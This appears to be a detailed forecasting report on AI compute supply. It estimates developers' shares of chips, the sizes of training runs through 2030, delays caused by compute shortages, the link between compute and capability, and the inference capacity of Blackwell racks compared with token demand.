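OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's running compute, and all five developers probably used less than half. The rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, generating images, and running other companies' models. Dividing the first three companies' running compute by the 20 million H100e sold would give only 18%, because that total includes chips still waiting to be installed.

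The estimate for OpenAI is one of the best supported. OpenAI disclosed that it used 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted these figures into chip counts using the power each Nvidia generation needs. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, close to the 1.74 million in the table. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when they give 506,000 and 384,000.

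The estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are less reliable because they depend on how Google and Meta divide their chips between AI research and the rest of their businesses, which neither company discloses in detail.

A single developer's capacity arrives one building at a time, so the exact date it comes online can matter as much as the growth rate. According to Epoch AI, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre grew from zero in September 2025 to about 280,000 H100e in October and 560,000 in April 2026. If all of the second 280,000 had been running by the end of December, SpaceXAI's year-end total would have been about 45% higher.

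The share of the world's compute that developers already use limits how long their own compute can grow faster than the total. Epoch AI gives an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If supply limits meant the world's stock only doubled each year, the two companies would reach 80% in two years. Leading developers can therefore maintain their growth during a supply shortage by taking a larger share, but the worse the shortage, the sooner they have to slow down.

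Epoch AI estimates that continuing to grow fourfold a year after that would require the industry to more than double its investment every year. Total AI investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

Competition for existing chips may slow the leading developers sooner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October. If these are Blackwells, Google's price is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the $1.30–1.60 that long contracts cost in August 2025. The contracts may differ in length and what they include, but the gap suggests taking compute from others has become much more expensive.

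## From computing power to training runs and capability

A developer must decide how many of its chips to use for a single training run and for how long. These two choices determine how many FLOP go into its next model. Forecasters usually compare that number with the FLOP used to train past models.

### The training formula

The compute used by a training run is:

training FLOP = chips × peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

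Suppose a developer trains on 20 million H100e for six months at 40% utilisation. At the H100's 16-bit speed, this gives:

20 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP

That is about 250 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. At 8-bit precision the same chips would perform twice as many operations, so forecasts in FLOP are comparable only if they assume the same precision.

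Utilisation of 40% may be too high for current training methods. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15–35% for pretraining, the main stage of learning from data. That range is for chips with the H100's peak speed but slower connections. They assume 5–20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from scored attempts, because much of the work is generating text. If half of the six months went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the average would drop to 25% and the run would total only 7.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

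Developers can't make up for a lack of chips by training for years. A developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms, so a very long run risks being out of date before it ends. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 72 days, and GPT-4 reportedly took about 100. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. Assuming that share is measured on a logarithmic scale, growth of 4.5-fold a year would fall to about 2.7-fold if runs stopped getting longer and developers didn't add chips faster.

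### Epoch AI's projection for 2030

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that chip supply would allow in 2030:

1. The number of AI chips made each year grows by 30–100%, in line with plans for packaging and HBM, and new chips get 44% faster each year.
2. The industry makes 10–37 million leading-edge wafers in total by 2030, and about 20% of them go to data-centre GPUs.
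3. One developer has 10–40% of the world's stock of AI chips, with a best guess of 33% for the leader.
4. That developer uses 80% of its chips for training and the rest to serve users, which leaves 26% of the world's stock for one run.
5. The run lasts two to nine months.

The 80% figure assumes that serving last year's models takes as much compute as training them did. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the developer needs four units of compute to train new models for every unit it uses for serving, so training takes 80% of the total.

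The median result was 100 million H100e for a single run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 80% confidence interval ran from 20 million to 400 million H100e, or 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

These numbers are reasonably consistent. If 100 million H100e is 26% of the world's stock, the total is about 385 million. The middle of the wafer range (on a logarithmic scale) gives about 3.8 million wafers for GPUs, enough for 108 million chips at 28 per wafer. To reach 385 million H100e, the average chip would have to be 3.6 times as fast as an H100, which is plausible if chips improve by 44% a year.

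The width of the FLOP range is more doubtful. Epoch AI says developers would train for longer if chips were scarce, but its model uses a positive correlation between growth in chip production and run length. This looks like a sign error. It makes the range too wide by pairing plentiful chips with long runs and scarce chips with short ones.

Epoch AI projected that electricity would be a tighter limit than chips, holding the largest training run to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of that size would need only about 16 million H100e for six months at 8-bit precision.

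Later evidence gives reasons both to raise and to lower the chip estimate. The industry had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. To reach 385 million by the end of 2030, the total has to grow only 1.8-fold a year, well below its recent rate. But one developer's share now looks smaller than Epoch AI assumed. OpenAI used 11–15% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users that year. That leaves 6–7% of the world's compute for all its research and training, about a quarter of the 26% in the projection. With 6.5% of 385 million H100e, the median run would be about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

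Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, reaches a similar number by extending the trend in training compute, which has grown 4–5-fold a year since 2010. At that pace, the largest run would use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that chip constraints are "significant" but unlikely to stop the largest models from growing at current rates until 2030, provided that investment continues. It says that using 100,000 times GPT-4's compute would be technically possible by 2030, and that 10,000 times would be enough to stay on trend. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Epoch AI's median is 45,000 times as much. The report cites a single study for its figures and for a developer's share of 10–40%, which is Epoch AI's range. Its conclusion is therefore a newer interpretation of the 2024 projection and shouldn't count as independent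 support.

### When scarcity slows the largest run

The largest training run, like a single company's computing power, can grow faster than the world's stock of chips only while its share of that stock rises. According to Epoch AI, a frontier training run in 2025 used only about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was running.

If runs stay the same length, a version of the earlier formula for using up an input gives the time until a run reaches its maximum share:

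years = ln(maximum share ÷ current share) ÷ ln(growth in training compute ÷ growth in the world's stock)

The next table assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and counts from September 2025.

| Most that one run can use | World's stock grows 2.5-fold a year | World's stock grows 1.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26% (Epoch AI's 2024 estimate) | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 6.5% (OpenAI's research and training compute in 2025) | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |

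After that, the largest training run can grow only as fast as the world's stock of AI chips, unless a developer gains a larger share of that stock or moves chips from serving users to training. A shortage of packaging or memory could therefore have little effect on the growth of the largest run for a year or more and then slow it abruptly.

Developers could concentrate much more of their compute in final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that these runs took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models the companies never released. Final runs probably had a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

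If OpenAI had put half of its 1.74 million H100e into one six-month run at the end of 2025, the run would have used about 5.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 11 times as much as Grok 4. That increase equals a year and a half of growth at fivefold a year and would have required no new chips, but OpenAI would have had to stop every experiment for six months.

### Lead times and spending limits

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Epoch AI argued that bigger investments in compute take longer to pay off because they require bigger construction projects.

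| A developer's investment in compute | What it has to arrange | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting GPUs | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying GPUs | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major fab upgrade | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

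Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute investment adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay it to around 2035.

The delay of about five years builds up if investors wait for the results of each year's expansion before paying for the next one. The 67-fold increase from $15 billion to $1 trillion adds only 1.8 years to the lead time of the last project. Investors confident enough to fund several stages at once would avoid much of the waiting.

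Companies may also be able to build faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, compared with the usual year or two, and developers can apply for permits before they have funding. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, but thought training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years if developers used a larger share of their chips for training.

The slowdown hadn't appeared in spending by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Part of that growth reflects higher prices, though.

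Another argument is that developers will run out of money. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay from 2025, calculates that the computing power of frontier training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improved only 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth came from higher spending. On that trend, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the essay considers unaffordable unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops rising, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years.

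One commenter on the essay argued that chip designers' profit margins would shrink if spending stopped growing, so each dollar would buy more compute. The author replied that even eliminating those margins would save less than three years. The commenter preferred to start from supply, as Dean's forecast does, and expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold. Together these rates give 1.56-fold annual growth, which would repeat the 2,000-fold increase in about 17 years.

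The essay describes the cost of a single training system, but a developer's older chips keep working. If its stock of computing power has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and spending then stays flat while compute per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year, the stock still grows about 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third. Epoch AI similarly sees no reason to expect progress to stall when spending levels off.

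### Turning a shortage into a delay

Suppose a developer has a fraction *s* less compute than planned, but its compute keeps growing by a factor of *g* each year. It reaches any given level late by:

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *s*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

A 30% shortfall in the total computing power available for training causes a delay of 0.39 years, or 4.7 months, if that total grows 2.5-fold a year. Losing 30% of one year's new chips causes only about half that delay, as calculated earlier.

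Better algorithms shorten the delay in reaching a given level of capability, because they let developers get the same performance with less compute. The usual estimate is a threefold improvement each year. Effective compute is compute multiplied by this improvement, so if compute grows 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold (2.5 × 3).

| Shortfall in compute | Delay with compute growth alone | Delay if algorithms also improve threefold a year |
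|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 0.6 months |
| 30% | 4.7 months | 2.1 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 80% | 21 months | 10 months |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that studies are consistent with algorithmic progress of twofold to sixfold a year. A 30% shortfall causes a delay of 2.7 months at the twofold rate and 1.6 months at the sixfold rate.

Slower growth that lasts for years is much more serious than a one-off shortfall. If compute grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, a developer has 3.8 times less of it after three years. Planned growth would have multiplied compute by 15.6 over that time, a level the developer now reaches after 5.9 years, or 2.9 years late. The general formula, for a level planned for year *T* when growth falls from *g* to *h*, is:

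delay = *T* × (ln *g* ÷ ln *h* − 1)

Each planned year of growth therefore takes the developer almost two years. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 4.8-fold a year instead of 7.5-fold, and the three-year delay shrinks to about 10 months.

### Does algorithmic progress need compute too?

The shorter delays assume that researchers improve algorithms just as fast when compute is scarce. But they need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this with an equation from the economics of research:

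growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

*A* is the efficiency of algorithms and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find. After a while, *A* grows at a steady fraction λ/β of the growth rate of *E*. If growth in experiment compute halves, so does growth in algorithmic efficiency. (These are continuous growth rates, the logarithms of the yearly factors.)

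In this model, algorithmic progress eventually does nothing to reduce the delay from a compute shortage. When compute growth falls from 2.5-fold to 1.6-fold a year, algorithmic progress slows from threefold to about 1.8-fold a year, and the three-year target is again reached 2.9 years late. If a one-off 30% compute shortfall also reduces the compute available for experiments and is never made up, the delay gradually rises from 2.1 months towards 4.7 months.

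Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of software task an agent can complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's 2025 spending projections implied that its compute growth would slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, agents would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If agents must succeed 80% of the time, the delay is seven years.

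The model leaves out human researchers, who might find better algorithms without more compute. When Whitfill and colleagues add them, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small partly because the number of researchers has grown much more slowly than compute.

Some algorithms also depend on compute because they help large models more than small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern features from small models, one at a time and in combination, and found that most made only a small difference. They also found that the older LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of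 performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

They could explain a 3,360-fold gain by extrapolating to larger models. The move from LSTMs to Transformers, plus a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Both changes helped more as models grew. If this is right, some of what looks like steady algorithmic progress came from using the same ideas with more compute, and slower compute growth would slow that progress even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate. But the extrapolation is long, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion.

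*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) presents evidence that many algorithmic innovations take little compute to develop. It catalogues 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them on hardware no faster than eight H100s. For innovations that used significant resources, compute requirements doubled each year. The world's compute has grown faster than that, but if its growth slowed to 1.6-fold a year, the requirements would outpace it.

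Barnett's 50% figure counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues found that a few innovations produced most of the gains. If the most valuable innovations were also the ones that needed a lot of compute, a compute shortage would slow progress by more than half.

Economic estimates also disagree about how easily research labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds in its main model that labour can readily replace compute. In an alternative version, where experiments have to grow along with frontier models, labour can hardly replace it at all. The paper's data on research compute and wages were limited.

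AI systems that do research won't necessarily remove the constraint, because they also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models the effective number of AI researchers as their inference compute multiplied by a factor for their capability. In that model, a chip shortage would reduce both the number of experiments and the effective number of AI researchers available to plan them.

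The effect would probably take time to appear. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the pace of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. Researchers would still have ideas to try on their existing chips and would learn to use those chips better.

A forecaster could therefore assume that algorithmic progress is independent of compute for shortages of a few months. For a slowdown lasting years, it is safer to calculate the delay with and without that assumption. In the three-year example, this gives delays of 10 months and 2.9 years, and there isn't enough evidence yet to tell which is closer.

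### How closely capability follows compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They related the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression controlled for release period and developer.

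Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a 50% score to 69%, while a 30% cut in compute would lower a 50% score to 47%. Reaching the same score took 7.5 times less compute in the last period than in the first, or about 3.5-fold algorithmic progress a year. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate 3.5-fold, using different data, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

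Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. They got that figure by analysing the best models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the differences in performance. Even after allowing for developer and release period, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times more efficiently than those near the bottom. A 30% compute shortage is small by comparison, so it could easily go unnoticed in any one model's score.

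The regression also can't fully separate the effect of compute from that of other spending by developers. A company that trains a much larger model may also give it better data and more of its researchers' time. The regression adjusts for differences between developers on average, but not for a developer's extra effort on its most important models. It also counts only training compute, so if earlier experiments produced better algorithms, it attributes their effect to the release period or the developer and understates how much capability depends on compute overall.

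Comparing models from the same family avoids some of these problems, because the models use nearly the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizon rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of training compute. But they compared only two families, and the gains seemed to level off in the largest models. If that levelling-off is real, slower compute growth would cause longer delays. In a version of their forecast that includes it, AI becomes able to do one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

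Their longer record, from 2018 to 2025, is weaker evidence that compute caused the improvement, because compute and time horizon both grew exponentially and any two such trends will appear closely related. The record has no period in which compute growth slowed sharply, which would be a much better test.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The paper's estimate implies that ten times as much compute adds about 15 points, and that a 30% shortfall in compute lowers the score by 2.3 points. The paper assumes that better algorithms and more compute have the same effect. It notes that the underlying estimates treat algorithmic gains as equal at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains vary with scale.

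Higher scores don't always make a model worth its cost, either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as its compute predicted. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its index, on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A forecaster can estimate how much a chip shortage will reduce index scores, but nobody yet knows what score a model needs to do a particular job.

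## From computing power to inference capacity

Peak FLOP/s is a poor guide to how many tokens a chip can serve. A forum essay, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, gives an extreme example, in which 20 H100s run a 1.6-terabyte model for one user. Calculating each token takes about 0.05 milliseconds, but reading the model from memory takes 27 milliseconds. Because the chips spend more than 99% of their time waiting for data, doubling their memory bandwidth would nearly double their output, but doubling their FLOP/s would add almost nothing.

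### Prefill and decode

Inference has two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and save intermediate results for every token in a store called the KV cache. During decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they read through the model's parameters and the user's cache again.

Computing speed usually limits prefill, because the chips read the parameters once and use them on thousands of prompt tokens. Memory bandwidth usually limits decode, because the chips must read the parameters again for each token a user receives. Companies therefore serve many users in a batch, so that one reading produces a token for each of them. But every user has a separate KV cache, which takes up memory and also has to be read, so memory size limits how many users can share a chip.

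### Epoch AI's model of a Blackwell rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's Blackwell racks could serve. It assumes they all run Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch AI's index in May 2026. Nvidia had sold 1.9 million GB200 GPUs and 1.5 million GB300 GPUs by the end of 2025, together about 40% of the world's AI computing power.

Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token. In a large batch, different tokens need different parameters, so the chips have to read all of them. At 4 bits each, the parameters take 500 GB. A GB200 rack reads 576 terabytes per second, so reading them all once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

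For each stage, Epoch AI calculates two times and takes the longer one:

time = max(calculation time, data-movement time)

The next table gives both times for a batch of *B* requests, each with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer.

| Stage | Calculation | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1.0 × *B* ms | 0.9 + 0.0005 × *B* ms |
| Decode (all 1,000 tokens) | 0.5 × *B* ms | 868 + 0.5 × *B* ms |

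With a single user, decode takes 868 milliseconds of reading and half a millisecond of calculation. A rack can use the waiting time to start on the next batch's prompts, a technique called chunked prefill. The two kinds of work then overlap, and the time for a whole batch is roughly:

max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) ms

The two terms are equal at about 870 users. Below that number, memory speed sets the rack's output. Above it, calculation does, and adding users only makes the service slower for each of them:

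| Users in the batch | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 667,000 | 330 |

The switching point is imprecise because Epoch AI's text in one place gives 0.3 instead of 0.5 for the decode calculation. Using 0.3 would move the switch to about 1,090 users.

Another technique, speculative decoding, uses a small model to predict several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the predictions in one pass, and each correct one saves a later pass. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode output for a given batch size and raises total output by a factor of 1.6–2. The technique helps only while memory speed limits output.

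### Calibration on measured runs

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs in SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark that used Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same architecture. The model fit best when it assumed that chips reach 65% of peak calculation speed and 30% of peak memory speed, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These corrections lower the estimated output of a GB200 rack from about 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000.

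The corrections also change the number of users a rack needs before calculation becomes the limit. It would now be around 12,000 without speculative decoding, or roughly 1,500 if speculative decoding cut the number of passes to a third. The 400,000 figure is close to 65% of the ideal maximum of 667,000, so it seems to be based on batches large enough for calculation to be the limit.

That makes the figure somewhat optimistic. The uncorrected model overestimated the test runs' output fivefold on average, though the error was smaller for runs with high output. The largest Kimi runs also used much less hardware than a full rack, so the estimate for a rack extrapolates beyond the test data.

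### Prompt length and memory size

The estimate for all the Blackwell racks depends heavily on prompt length. Epoch AI tested 25,000 tokens because that is about the average for requests from coding agents, though some coding sessions reach several hundred thousand. The third column below adds the prompt tokens that the racks would process along with the answers.

| Prompt and answer length | Answer tokens per second | All tokens per second |
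|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 64.5 billion |

The same chips produce 40 times as many answer tokens with the shortest prompts as with the longest. A prompt that is 16 times as long needs 16 times as much calculation with the model's parameters and about 256 times as much for attention, the step that relates each token to all the earlier ones. If prompt tokens are counted too, capacity falls only 2.8-fold from the shortest prompts to the longest. A forecast in tokens should therefore include the prompt length and which tokens are counted.

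In Epoch AI's model, calculation becomes the limit at 130 users with 25,000-token prompts, compared with 869 users with 8,000-token prompts, even though Epoch AI describes long requests as "more deeply memory-bound". Caching may explain the discrepancy. Epoch AI treats every request as new, but an agent sends many requests in a row, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes that later requests often repeat much of the earlier conversation. If 95% of a 128,000-token prompt is already in the cache, prefill needs 10 to 20 times less calculation. The chips still have to read the entire cache for every new token, so memory speed matters again. The 500 million figure is therefore probably too low for agents that reuse their caches.

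Epoch AI's figures imply that those caches take about 35 kilobytes of memory per token, or 0.3 GB for a short request and 4.5 GB for a very long one. After storing Kimi K2.6, a GB200 rack has room for the caches of at most 40,000 short requests or 2,800 very long ones. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. The model takes up 500 GB, which leaves room for about 450 short requests or 30 very long ones.

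The rack can hold ten times as many requests per GPU as the server, although each of its GPUs has only 2.3 times as much memory. This is because the rack keeps one copy of the model for 72 GPUs, while the server needs a copy for every eight. Operators can spread a model across several servers, but the slower connections between servers reduce the benefit.

Agents can also leave a cache in memory while they wait for a program to finish. SemiAnalysis writes that long conversations strain HBM capacity and force operators to move caches to ordinary DRAM or solid-state drives. This saves HBM but increases demand for DRAM, which the makers of HBM also produce.

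### Why memory supply counts twice

Memory supply affects both how many accelerators can be built and how much inference each one can serve. If HBM supply falls 20% short, chip designers could build 20% fewer accelerators, which would reduce every kind of serving by 20%. Or they could put 20% less memory in each accelerator by using fewer stacks, which would reduce output only where memory speed or size is the limit.

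Adding memory to each chip involves the same trade-off. In Epoch AI's model, each GPU in a GB200 rack has 186 GB of memory and reads it at 8 terabytes per second. With eight stacks, each stack provides about 23 GB and 1 terabyte per second. A ninth stack would raise the GPU's memory capacity and read speed by 12.5%. The next table shows how this would change the industry's total output, depending on which input is scarce. It assumes that each GPU serves the same number of users as before.

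| Scarce input | Number of accelerators | Serving limited by memory speed | Serving limited by calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | −11% | No change | −11% |
| Packaging | About −4% | About +8% | About −4% |
| Logic wafers | No change | +12.5% | No change |

The packaging row assumes that the interposer grows only by the area of the new stack, which is optimistic because an odd number of stacks doesn't fit neatly.

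When HBM is scarce, adding a ninth stack to each accelerator doesn't raise the industry's total memory bandwidth, because the same number of stacks is spread over fewer accelerators. The simplest way to forecast total bandwidth is to multiply the number of stacks by the bandwidth of each. A forecaster who lowers the number of accelerators because HBM is short, and then also lowers the memory in each one, may count the same shortage twice.

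The 8-layer stacks planned for 2027 also look better by this method than they do when measured in gigabytes. A stack's bandwidth depends on the number and speed of its data connections, not on its number of layers. If memory makers put the same DRAM dies into 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones, they get 50% more stacks and total bandwidth. But each accelerator has room for fewer users, and the industry has to package more accelerators to use all the stacks.

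### How fast inference capacity grows

In the May analysis, the total computing power of the world's AI chips grows 3.4-fold a year and their total memory speed grows 4.1-fold. Epoch AI expects the slower of the two to determine how fast inference capacity grows in the long run. When it modelled short and very long requests separately, capacity grew about 3.4-fold a year for both.

In November, Epoch AI published a different measure, the Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as by FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales to calculate the growth figures mentioned at the start, 4.6-fold for serving agents and 2.6-fold for 8-bit computing power. The average unit of computing power could therefore serve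 77% more agent work than a year earlier.

The connections between chips are probably a bigger reason than faster memory on each chip. A B200 reads memory 2.4 times as fast as an H100, but it also does 8-bit calculations 2.5 times as fast, so the ratio of memory speed to calculation speed hardly changed. When their memory is full, the eight-H100 server and the GB200 rack above both take about 24 milliseconds to read all of it, and in that time each produces one token per user. The rack has ten times as many users per GPU, so it produces ten times as many tokens per GPU, unless calculation becomes the limit first. A shift from older servers to racks can therefore increase capacity for long requests much faster than it increases FLOP/s.

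A benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, also suggests that inference capacity per megawatt has grown faster than computing power. It replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks support up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its H200 servers. By Epoch AI's figures, peak computing power per megawatt rose only about 1.8-fold between the H100 and the GB200. Nvidia's figure is its most favourable result, but even half that gain would be far larger than the gain in peak computing power.

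The May analysis would have missed most of this effect. It covers only Blackwell racks, so it leaves out the move away from older servers. It also treats slow communication between chips as part of a loss of memory speed that stays the same in later years, even if the connections improve.

The 4.6-fold figure isn't a safe rate to extend, because it covers only one year and the shift to racks can happen only once. The next generation could bring another jump, though. According to *More Performance From Every Byte*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Elmeleegy, 2026), memory per GPU rose only about 3% from Blackwell Ultra to Vera Rubin, while agent output per dollar rose by up to 30 times. If Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks run at 11 gigabits per second per connection, its memory is about 2.8 times as fast as Blackwell Ultra's. Most of the 30-fold gain must come from elsewhere, such as better software and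 networking, or from testing at a speed that the older system could barely reach.

No single index will fit all uses equally well. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes how widely agents for different tasks vary in the amount of calculation they need relative to memory speed and size. A forecaster could use growth in 8-bit computing power as a cautious estimate and Li's figure as a high one for agents, at least until the index covers more years.

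### Comparing supply with token demand

Nobody publishes a count of the tokens that customers want, so Epoch AI uses several substitutes:

- Google said it was processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, which probably includes prompts.
- The newsletter Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all companies, or about 5 billion per second.
- Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about a million answer tokens per employee per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers.
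- Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million answer tokens at Kimi K2.6's price.

Google's total and the worldwide total have both grown about tenfold a year. If each of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day used as much as a Meta employee or an Apple engineer, together they would need 200 million to 4 billion answer tokens per second. The top of that range is very generous, because it assumes that engineers worldwide typically use as much as one company's spending limit allows.

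Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of computing power is probably near, especially for long requests. But its comparison with Exponential View's total sets a supply figure that counts only answers against a demand figure that probably also counts prompts. If both sides include prompts, the Blackwell racks could process 13 times the estimated demand with the longest requests and 36 times with the shortest. With demand growing tenfold a year, the earlier formula for how long an input lasts also gives the time until demand catches up:

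| Prompt length | Capacity ÷ demand | Years if capacity grows 3.4-fold a year | Years if it grows 4.6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 36 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 25,000 tokens | 31 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 128,000 tokens | 13 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

The 13-fold margin is too high because it is based on every rack running at full speed day and night and only serving users. If three-quarters of the racks are installed, half of those are serving users, and average traffic is half of peak traffic, the margin shrinks to 2.4-fold.

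The models that people use may also be bigger than Kimi K2.6. GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much per answer token as Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that about half of GPT-5.5's price is profit and that Kimi K2.6 sells at close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to run. If all demand were for models like GPT-5.5, the margin would drop to about 0.65, which would mean a shortage has already begun. Including the chips that Epoch AI left out would raise the margin to 1.6 at most. But much of Google's traffic is probably search summaries from models much smaller than Kimi K2.6.

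Under reasonable assumptions, a shortage could therefore start anytime from 2025 to 2030. With capacity growing 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold, doubling the initial ratio of capacity to demand delays the shortage by about eight months.

### Signs of rationing in 2026

Anthropic lowered its usage quotas during peak hours in 2026 and encouraged off-peak use. This shows that the company was short of capacity at busy times, but it is weak evidence of a worldwide shortage. Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee and have little reason to limit their use, so a company may need quotas even when it could rent more chips. Anthropic also used at most about a tenth of the world's running compute at the end of 2025.

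The rising rents for old GPUs and the high price Google agreed to pay SpaceX are better evidence, because they reflect demand from many companies. But developers also rent chips for training, so we can't tell from these prices how much of the shortage comes from inference.

### Reasons to doubt a lasting shortfall

Token counts overstate how much work the chips do. Suppose an agent makes 50 requests, and each adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and resends all of it. The requests total 2.55 million prompt tokens, but only 100,000 of them are new. With a perfect cache, the chips would process each new token once and reuse the saved results for the other 96%, although they would still have to store and read the cache.

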